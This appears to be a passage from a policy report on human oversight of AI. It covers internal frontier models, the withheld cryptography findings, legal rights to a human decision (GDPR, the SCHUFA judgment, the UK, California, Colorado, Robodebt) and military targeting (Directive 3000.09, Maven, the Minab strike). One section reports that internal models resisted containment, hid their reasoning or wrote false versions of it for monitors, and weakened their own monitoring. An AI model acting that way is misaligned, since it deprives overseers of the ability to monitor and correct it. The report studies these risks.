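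Google DeepMind gave a more modest account in October, the news site Decrypt reported. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The two companies' figures measure different things, so they are closer than they look. If Claude led a project and a person steered it now and then, DeepMind would count the changes that person steered among the 88 percent.

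Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling of progress implies for the people doing the research. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment. In Anthropic's example, models become 9 times better a year because computing power and methods each contribute a factor of 3. Doubled progress would make models 81 times better a year. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to contribute a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), which is three years of normal progress on methods in one.

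Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their labour and their experiments matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times for the start of the acceleration, and perhaps ten times by now, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve times. If labour counted twice as much as experiments, tripling the speed would take only about five times the labour, but even that would give a company a very large advantage over everyone who can't use its internal models.

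Internal use can also harm outsiders directly. Unreleased OpenAI models were behind the July attack on Hugging Face. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack. Vetting customers would not have prevented it, because nobody outside OpenAI had access to those models.

Some frameworks now cover internal models. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI required safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities even during development. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly. The company makes that decision itself, and a model could accomplish a lot in 30 days if it did research ten times faster than people. Anthropic also recommends that developers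 at this threshold restrict and monitor insiders, including the chief executive, because internal tools often have fewer limits than products.

### Models that staff doubt can be released

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

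People who are alarmed are more likely to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from two dozen sources how common the view is. But their description fits what OpenAI has disclosed about agents weakening their own monitoring. The sources disagreed about the remedy. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to keep future models for internal use only, or to stop training new ones, which comes close to the proposals in Congress to ban superintelligence.

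Keeping a model internal protects well against misuse by outsiders but much less against a model with bad aims of its own, and may even put that model where it can do the most damage. Anthropic's policy identifies AI companies as the most likely place for serious sabotage in the near term, because models there could influence how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether they are safe. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that Anthropic had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

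A company could compromise by selling products built on a strong model without giving customers the model's full abilities. For example, a chemist might get a list of promising compounds without being able to ask the model anything else. *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (The News International, 2026) compares this approach to the early, limited releases of the companies' most capable models. The model would still be running inside the company, with all the risks that involves.

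### The cryptography findings

Companies can also restrict access to what a model has found. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies withheld the names of the affected methods, their own techniques and the exact dates of the discoveries. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

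They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They do not consider the findings an immediate threat to the public. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to switch in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Anthropic had made a different choice in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes new attacks on a proposed signature scheme, HAWK, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them did little harm and helped other cryptographers. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was already choosing new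 standards and would gain confidence in those that survived. That is a strong argument for publishing attacks on methods still under consideration, but it applies less well to attacks on a system that banks already use and can't replace quickly.

Secrecy makes the warning harder to act on, though. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, it joined two other federal bodies in a statement that found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. A threat can be significant without being immediate, but a bank deciding how much to spend on switching early can't judge the threat for itself.

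### How much time restriction buys, and for whom

The best argument for restricting a model is that it gives defenders a head start. Anthropic reports that Mythos has already helped defenders secure critically important software through Project Glasswing. Restrictions are also easy to loosen if they prove excessive, whereas a developer that publishes weights too early can't take them back. Anthropic first gave access to a handful of organisations and later released a public version.

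The head start may be short. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research, and announcing a weakness tells the others there is something to find. If a rival took a year to find the same flaws, both companies would have replaced their own cryptography by then, but if it took three months, they would still be working on it and slower organisations might hardly have started. The value of a restriction therefore depends on how defenders use the time, which the developer largely can't control.

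The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming limited to two companies and the officials they consult. The same applies to the models, since a company that withholds one from the public can still use it to build the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. On that reading, Anthropic loses some sales by holding back a model but keeps the use it values most, while everyone outside falls further behind.

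Restriction also makes risks harder for outsiders to see. Customers and independent researchers find faults in public models every day, but they can't test a model they can't use. Regular outside evaluation would help, and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that it is possible. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's assessment, and an evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill is in a weak position to object. Access would be more useful if a law guaranteed it and someone other than the developer ruled on the redactions.

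## Legal rights to a human decision

When a machine refuses someone a loan or benefit, that person has no say in the controls described so far, because the developer or the organisation using the system chooses them. Lawmakers can change that either by giving the person a right, such as to have a human reconsider the refusal, or by putting a duty on whoever builds or uses the system, which applies even if nobody complains. The EU does both, in separate laws. A right does little for people who never learn that a machine was involved, and an organisation can often meet a duty just by having someone sign off.

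### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, it applies under three conditions. There must be a decision about an individual, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human involvement. A decision about a 40-euro refund for a lamp would normally be too minor to count.

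A decision can still count as "solely" automated under Article 22 when a person is involved, so a bank can't avoid the article by paying a clerk to approve whatever the system decides. Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a person's involvement counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data.

TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists three situations in which an organisation can make solely automated decisions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive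 data, such as health records.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right. A bank that makes automated decisions the article doesn't allow is therefore breaking the law even if no customer has objected. But where the decisions are allowed, a customer gets human intervention only by asking for it.

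### When a credit score is the decision

A German lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of the method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that Article 22 didn't apply to it because the lender had made the decision.

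The Court of Justice disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding of the German court that referred the case, that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

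Had the court ruled otherwise, there would have been a gap in OQ's legal protection. The bank would have owed her an explanation but didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA knew but would have owed her nothing under Article 22. The judgment also makes it harder to present a machine's decision as a human one. A loan officer who refuses everyone below a certain score takes part in the process, but the score has already determined the outcome.

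It is unclear how much a bank must rely on a credit score to count as relying on it "strongly". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores is an easy case, but one that refuses 60 is not. Even 98 refusals don't prove that the score caused them, since many of those people may also have had low incomes or unpaid debts that would have deterred any careful lender. The Court of Justice didn't have to address this because it accepted the German court's description as given. According to Michalsons, a South African law firm, it then sent the case back for the German court to decide whether an exemption in German law allowed the scoring.

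In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to score them. If a company considers these a trade secret, it must give them to a court or regulator, which weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. An explanation makes the right to contest a score more useful, because a score is hard to challenge without knowing how it was produced.

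### Britain changes the rule, and the EU considers it

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. At present, a bank may struggle to argue that an automated loan decision is "necessary" for the contract if its staff could assess the application. The proposal would let the bank rely on the contract exception even then. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, opposes the package and cites the Dutch scandal over automated welfare decisions.

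Article 22 has kept its old wording so far. The package's two halves had "diverged sharply" by June 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The half that amends the AI Act became law that summer. The half that amends the GDPR was still in negotiation in late May, when the Council of the European Union (2026), which represents the member governments, circulated another compromise text.

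The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force for automated decisions since 5 February 2026, removed the need for most organisations to have a contract, consent or a specific law before automating a significant decision. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Tight restrictions remain for sensitive data.

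Suppose software at a letting agency rejects a prospective tenant, using only her income and rental history. In the EU, the agency has to show that one of the three exceptions applies. In the UK, it can let the software reject her but must then give her a way to object. The practical difference is small for a company that could already rely on a contract, but larger for one that had no exception and would have had to employ someone to make the decision.

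The British Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and applying that test requires considering how far the decision relies on profiling. A minister can specify, with Parliament's approval, what does or doesn't count as meaningful. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so the rule wouldn't cover a decision if an officer could have looked at the file but never did.

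### The duties in Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or decides who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires the maker to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The amount of oversight has to fit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The maker builds some oversight measures into the product and identifies others for the organisation using it to carry out.

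The system must then let its overseers do five things, as far as appropriate. The table applies them to a recruiter who uses ranking software.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this means for the recruiter | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | She knows that it is unreliable for foreign degrees, and notices if it ranks all such applicants last | The maker never tested foreign degrees |
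| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training and the screen remind her that a high rank can be wrong | She knows about the bias and still follows the ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80 percent chance of doing the job well | The manual doesn't explain the score |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can interview someone near the bottom of the list | Her manager counts interviews as wasted time |
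| Interrupt it with a stop button or similar, so that it halts safely | She can freeze the rejections before any letters go out | She notices the fault after the letters have gone |

Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these duties, because a recruiter who has been warned about it may still be unable to tell which rankings are wrong. Article 14 also concerns what the overseer can do, and a recruiter who can override the ranking may never do so. Article 26 partly makes up for this by requiring the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

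A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as when a station camera matches a passer-by's face to a watch list. Nobody may act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each would accept 30 percent of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only 9 percent. But both compare the same two photographs, so they will often be misled by the same resemblance. The benefit shrinks further if the second person can see that the first has already confirmed the match.

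EU or national law can waive the separate checks for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider them disproportionate. This is a big gap because police and border authorities are among the most likely users of such cameras.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The Council adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

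The AI Act gives a rejected applicant a right to an explanation in many cases, but no general right to a human decision. She has to rely on the GDPR for that, and the employer may reply that the recruiter made the decision. If the recruiter nearly always follows the ranking, she can cite the SCHUFA judgment in response.

### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. California and Colorado have rules on automated decisions that take effect on 1 January 2027, but they treat human reviewers quite differently.

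*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's regulations cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. Systems are not covered if the business has a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. If a system is covered, the business must let people opt out beforehand or appeal afterwards to a human who can overturn the result. There are exceptions, including for some tools that only assess whether a job applicant can do the work. The regulations apply only to businesses above certain size thresholds, such as annual revenue of about 28 million dollars.

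Under a separate California law, in force since 2025, health insurers may use AI to process and approve requests for treatment, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Colorado has passed its own law on AI in health insurance decisions, which also takes effect in January, according to National Law Review.

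The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies whenever a system's output "materially influences" an important decision, even if a human makes the final decision. A person who gets a bad outcome can correct wrong data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". ZwillGen, an American law firm, thinks a company whose reviewers examine every case independently might still argue that the output had no material influence.

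The state's draft rules from October presume that a tool's output materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the output and reached a result consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate tools, because a reviewer who independently reaches the right answer will often match the tool's output. That is true, but companies can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. It seems reasonable to make the company produce records of that review, since it has them and the rejected applicant doesn't.

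| Rule | Decisions it covers | What the person can get | Effect of a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention and a chance to contest, if the company relies on a contract or consent | Takes the decision outside the rule if the review is real and a score hasn't in effect decided |
| UK, 2025 Act | Those with similar effects and no meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a chance to contest | Takes the decision outside these safeguards if the involvement is meaningful |
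| California, 2027 regulations | Significant decisions on credit, housing, education, work and health care | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | Takes the decision outside the rule if the reviewer passes the three-part test |
| Colorado, 2027 law | Those areas plus insurance and essential public services | Corrected data, and human review where commercially reasonable | No automatic exemption |

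Colorado residents can't sue to enforce these rights, because only the state's attorney general can bring a case, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. He may not be able to bring one yet either. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's previous AI law, which the new one replaces. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) quotes a court order that bars enforcement of either law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI won't file that request until 28 days after the attorney general finishes his rules. If he finishes on 1 January, enforcement can't begin before 12 February, even if the court rules on the day xAI files. The court issued the order because lawmakers were expected to replace the old law, and it made no finding on the merits, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*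 (2026).

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. The scheme compared the income people reported to the welfare agency every two weeks with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

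Suppose a student earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She earned 26,000 dollars in total, which averages 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The software would assume that she had earned 1,000 dollars in each fortnight on benefits, when she had earned nothing. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100 dollars, she would appear to owe 450 dollars for each of those 13 fortnights, or 5,850 dollars. She would in fact owe nothing. (The benefit rule is simplified, but the error is the one the scheme made.)

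Before Robodebt, staff checked mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payroll records. That limited them to about 20,000 cases a year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the agency expected to handle roughly 783,000 in 2016–17 with the new system. It could handle that many because it had stopped doing most of the checking. People who received a letter now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and those who didn't respond could lose money from their benefits or tax refunds.

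In approving a settlement in 2021, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. The government had collected around 751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2023, a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The scheme would have claimed the same false debts even if a clerk had applied the formula and signed each letter, because averaged income doesn't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The old checks protected people because staff could look for evidence that the formula lacked.

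Individual appeals didn't stop it either. In 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals began to rule that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal those rulings, but it kept sending the same kind of claim to other people. Those who appealed got a real human decision, but it helped only them. Preventing the harm required a duty on the government to have evidence before it claimed a debt, and someone with the power to enforce that duty in all cases.

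### Telling a review from a signature

Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" is a good list of what a regulator should look for. The reviewer needs training, relevant primary evidence, and authority to approve, change or override the decision. They also need enough information to understand what the system's output is for, where it is unreliable and which main factors produced it, and they can't default to that output.

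The draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published in August would have required a reviewer who hadn't made the original decision and, where feasible, didn't work under the person who had. They would also have barred managers from steering the reviewer or retaliating. SIFMA (2026), which represents the American securities industry, replied that competence and authority should matter, not organisational separation. A small firm may have nobody separate to ask. But separation affects authority, because a reviewer who has to tell her own boss that he was wrong has less authority than her job title suggests.

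The time a reviewer spends on each decision is easier to measure. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine procedures. Licensed doctors had signed the rejections, so an inspector applying California's rule on medical necessity wouldn't catch this practice by checking only who had signed.

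Courts can also ask what the reviewer knew. In 2021, a district court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's explanation that two employees had to agree before it dismissed a driver for suspected fraud. In 2023, the appeal court called the human role "not much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and the drivers had never had a personal conversation with any of them.

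Records of how often reviewers change a decision are useful but easy to misread. Suppose 500 people ask a lender to review a refusal, and its reviewers reverse five. That could mean the software is very accurate, or that nobody reads the files. To find out, a regulator could give 200 of the files to independent examiners and hide the original decisions from them. If the examiners would approve two of the loans, the lender's low reversal rate looks reasonable, but if they would approve 30, the reviewers are missing nearly all the mistakes.

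Colorado's August draft treated a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. That makes sense for a single case, but a lender that knew regulators were counting reversals could reverse a few refusals of small loans each month at little cost. Regulators would need to check which decisions the reviewers changed, as well as how many.

### Slower decisions

The main practical objection to these rights is that they delay good decisions. A machine can approve a loan in a minute, and an applicant who needs to repair a car gains nothing from waiting a week for a human to agree. Crenshaw also complains that Colorado hasn't estimated what its rules will cost businesses, which is a fair criticism because the rules take effect so soon.

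Most of the delay disappears if people are needed only for bad outcomes. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, the software refuses 2,000, and 200 of those ask for a review. At 20 minutes each, checking every application would take more than 3,300 hours, while doing the 200 reviews would take about 67. Colorado's review right and California's medical rule both apply only to bad outcomes, so a machine can still approve on its own.

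Research on joint decisions and Green's critique of oversight policies both suggest a objection that is harder to answer, which is that the human may decide worse than the machine. This is often true when the reviewer only repeats the software's analysis of the same data. A good appeal adds information the software didn't have, such as a payslip, a corrected address or an explanation for a gap in someone's income. Colorado's August draft therefore required a way for people to submit new evidence. Under the draft, a reviewer facing an unusual case would normally consider that evidence, while one who suspected a technical fault might correct the system and run the decision again.

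A right to appeal on request doesn't help people who don't ask. Many of the people Michigan's fraud software accused had never seen its questionnaires, so a right to reply was worthless to them. An agency should therefore have to produce evidence before it takes someone's money, whether or not the person answers. Colorado's law may not help much in such cases, because its definition of a consequential decision excludes some activities related to fraud prevention.

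A slow review can also do harm while it runs. Colorado's August draft would have required companies to acknowledge a request within 10 days, finish the review within 45 and, where possible, suspend the bad outcome in the meantime, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. SIFMA argued that the attorney general had no authority to require the suspension. Suspending the outcome makes sense when an agency is about to cut off a benefit, because the agency can keep paying for another six weeks and recover the money if it turns out to be right. It does little for someone a bank has refused a loan, since they still don't get the money.

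## Human judgment in military decisions

A missile strike, unlike a loan refusal, can't be reversed, so any human check on a mistaken target has to come before the weapon hits. The law of war requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel an attack if they learn that it isn't. Most of the argument about military AI concerns how much of this work software may do, and which decisions a person still has to make.

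### From detection to strike

Suppose an army uses drones to look for rocket launchers. Software can help at every step, and a person can intervene at any of them.

| Step | What software can do | What a person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pick out a vehicle in the drone's video | Which area to search |
| Identify | Label the vehicle a rocket launcher | Whether the label fits the other intelligence |
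| Select | Recommend it as a target and rank it against others | Whether to attack this vehicle |
| Plan | Match it with an aircraft and a bomb | Whether the likely harm to civilians is acceptable |
| Engage | Guide the weapon to the target | Whether to fire and, with some weapons, whether to abort |
| Assess | Compare images from before and after | Whether the strike hit the right thing |

An officer who has to order the shot is "in the loop", and an operator who can only abort it is "on the loop". A drone that searches for launchers with its radio off has no human in the loop once it leaves.

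An officer who makes the final decision may still depend on software for the information behind it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 attack near the Islamic State leader's compound in Syria, which US forces were raiding. The ground commander called in helicopters because Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, had detected a vehicle that American observers had missed. The vehicle was carrying three farm workers home. Two died and the third lost an arm.

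### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the US military's rules for these weapons. Designers must let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive permits weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, although people often think it requires someone to approve every strike. The commander may have exercised the required judgment hours earlier, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time limit. A weapon that can't stay within those limits has to end the engagement or ask an operator.

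Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a weapon instructed to engage any tank of a certain model is selecting its own targets, which makes it autonomous.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before use. They check that the weapon leaves room for human judgment, that its limits on time and area work, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before use, they also check the test results and the operators' training. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms or intended targets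 requires a new review.

| Weapon and use | Does it need the senior review? |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on tanks an operator chose | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| A supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against a salvo of missiles | No |
| A supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat against drones | No |
| A jammer that disables enemy drones by itself | No, because it uses no lethal or physical force |
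| A drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds | Yes |
| The ship's gun, if it may also select people as targets | Yes |

The exemptions mostly cover defence against objects, where there are only seconds to respond and a mistake is less likely to kill someone. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for any weapon in "cases of urgent military need", which is when the pressure to skip testing is greatest. The directive also doesn't cover mines or cyber operations, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that it doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

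The review also would not apply to software that only recommends targets to an officer. The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, and it treats a weapon that suggests targets as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the targets. The software that has most changed how the US military chooses targets can therefore be used without the directive's strictest check.

The 2023 text appears to remain in force, although the Pentagon is reorganising around autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). An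 internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for it, according to a 2 December report (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A command created to use such weapons will probably want faster approvals, so the waiver may matter more than it has so far.

### "Appropriate" judgment and "meaningful" control

The directive doesn't define "appropriate levels", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving that ambiguity in place. The phrase is deliberately vague, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that it has been central to the US position at the United Nations, where American diplomats have argued that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. Their argument is reasonable, since a sailor with ten seconds to stop a missile can't deliberate like an officer planning an attack on a building.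 But such a flexible standard is also hard to violate, because the officials who approve a weapon decide what counts as appropriate.

Many other states want "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced in 2013. It means that a person should understand what the weapon will do, decide on the attack and answer for it. On its own, "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, made the demand more concrete in 2021. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. It would let the rest target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only in places without civilians. It would also limit how long and over how large an area they operate, and require that a person can supervise them and switch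 them off in time.

Under the American directive, senior officials could approve a drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds, if tests showed that it worked as intended. The Red Cross might accept it too, if the valley had no villages and the search lasted an hour. A drone that looked for armed men instead could still pass the American review, but the Red Cross would ban it however well it performed.

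In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the head of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Governments will miss that deadline. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 and couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of one, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a treaty. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers led to a weaker text, which leaves open whether any future measures will be binding.

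Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A ban without them could still make such weapons disreputable, but it wouldn't bind the countries most able to build them.

### A thousand targets in a day

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Maven is a targeting platform built by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes in minutes instead of hours or days (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Anthropic's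 Claude quickly scans and summarises documents for it.

A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one about every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. A hundred teams working in parallel could spend 2 hours and 24 minutes on each target and finish at the same rate. Much of the work also came earlier. Albergotti's sources say that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of fixed Iranian targets compiled over decades and subject to review by military lawyers. Reviewers would normally have checked the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the attack.

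So neither the 86 seconds nor a long list of prepared targets shows how careful the review was. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many people reviewed targets, how long each spent, and how many targets were new. Even more important are what reviewers saw on their screens, such as the date of the latest satellite image, and how many targets they rejected. If they rejected, say, 80 of the first 1,000 targets, they were probably looking at the evidence. If they rejected none, either the list was excellent or the review was a formality. The Pentagon hasn't published these figures.

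Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target. The time pressure may well have grown after the first day, as the military worked through the targets it had prepared in advance. O'Connor writes that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted.

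### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182. The school had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, but a wall had separated the two since 2015, according to an analysis of satellite images cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that the preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

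Several people could have caught the mistake. Albergotti's sources blame analysts who overlooked the new walls and separate entrance, or never added the school to the database. A simple internet search might have found the school. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school. Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that just before the war senior officers bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the officers did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets.

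AI's role in the Minab strike is disputed. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target (reported in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (reported in Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played, if any.

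These accounts may all be true. If the database listed the school as part of a naval base, Maven could have recommended it as a target while working as designed. That would still be a fault in the software if Palantir should have made it refuse targets with outdated intelligence, or at least made the warnings hard to dismiss. The remedy may even be more automation. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest checking each target automatically against public maps and sending any mismatch to a person. That could well have caught this mistake, provided commanders didn't bypass the new warning too.

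David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If he was right, the strike met the usual demand for a human in the loop, but it may still have broken the law. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and the UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

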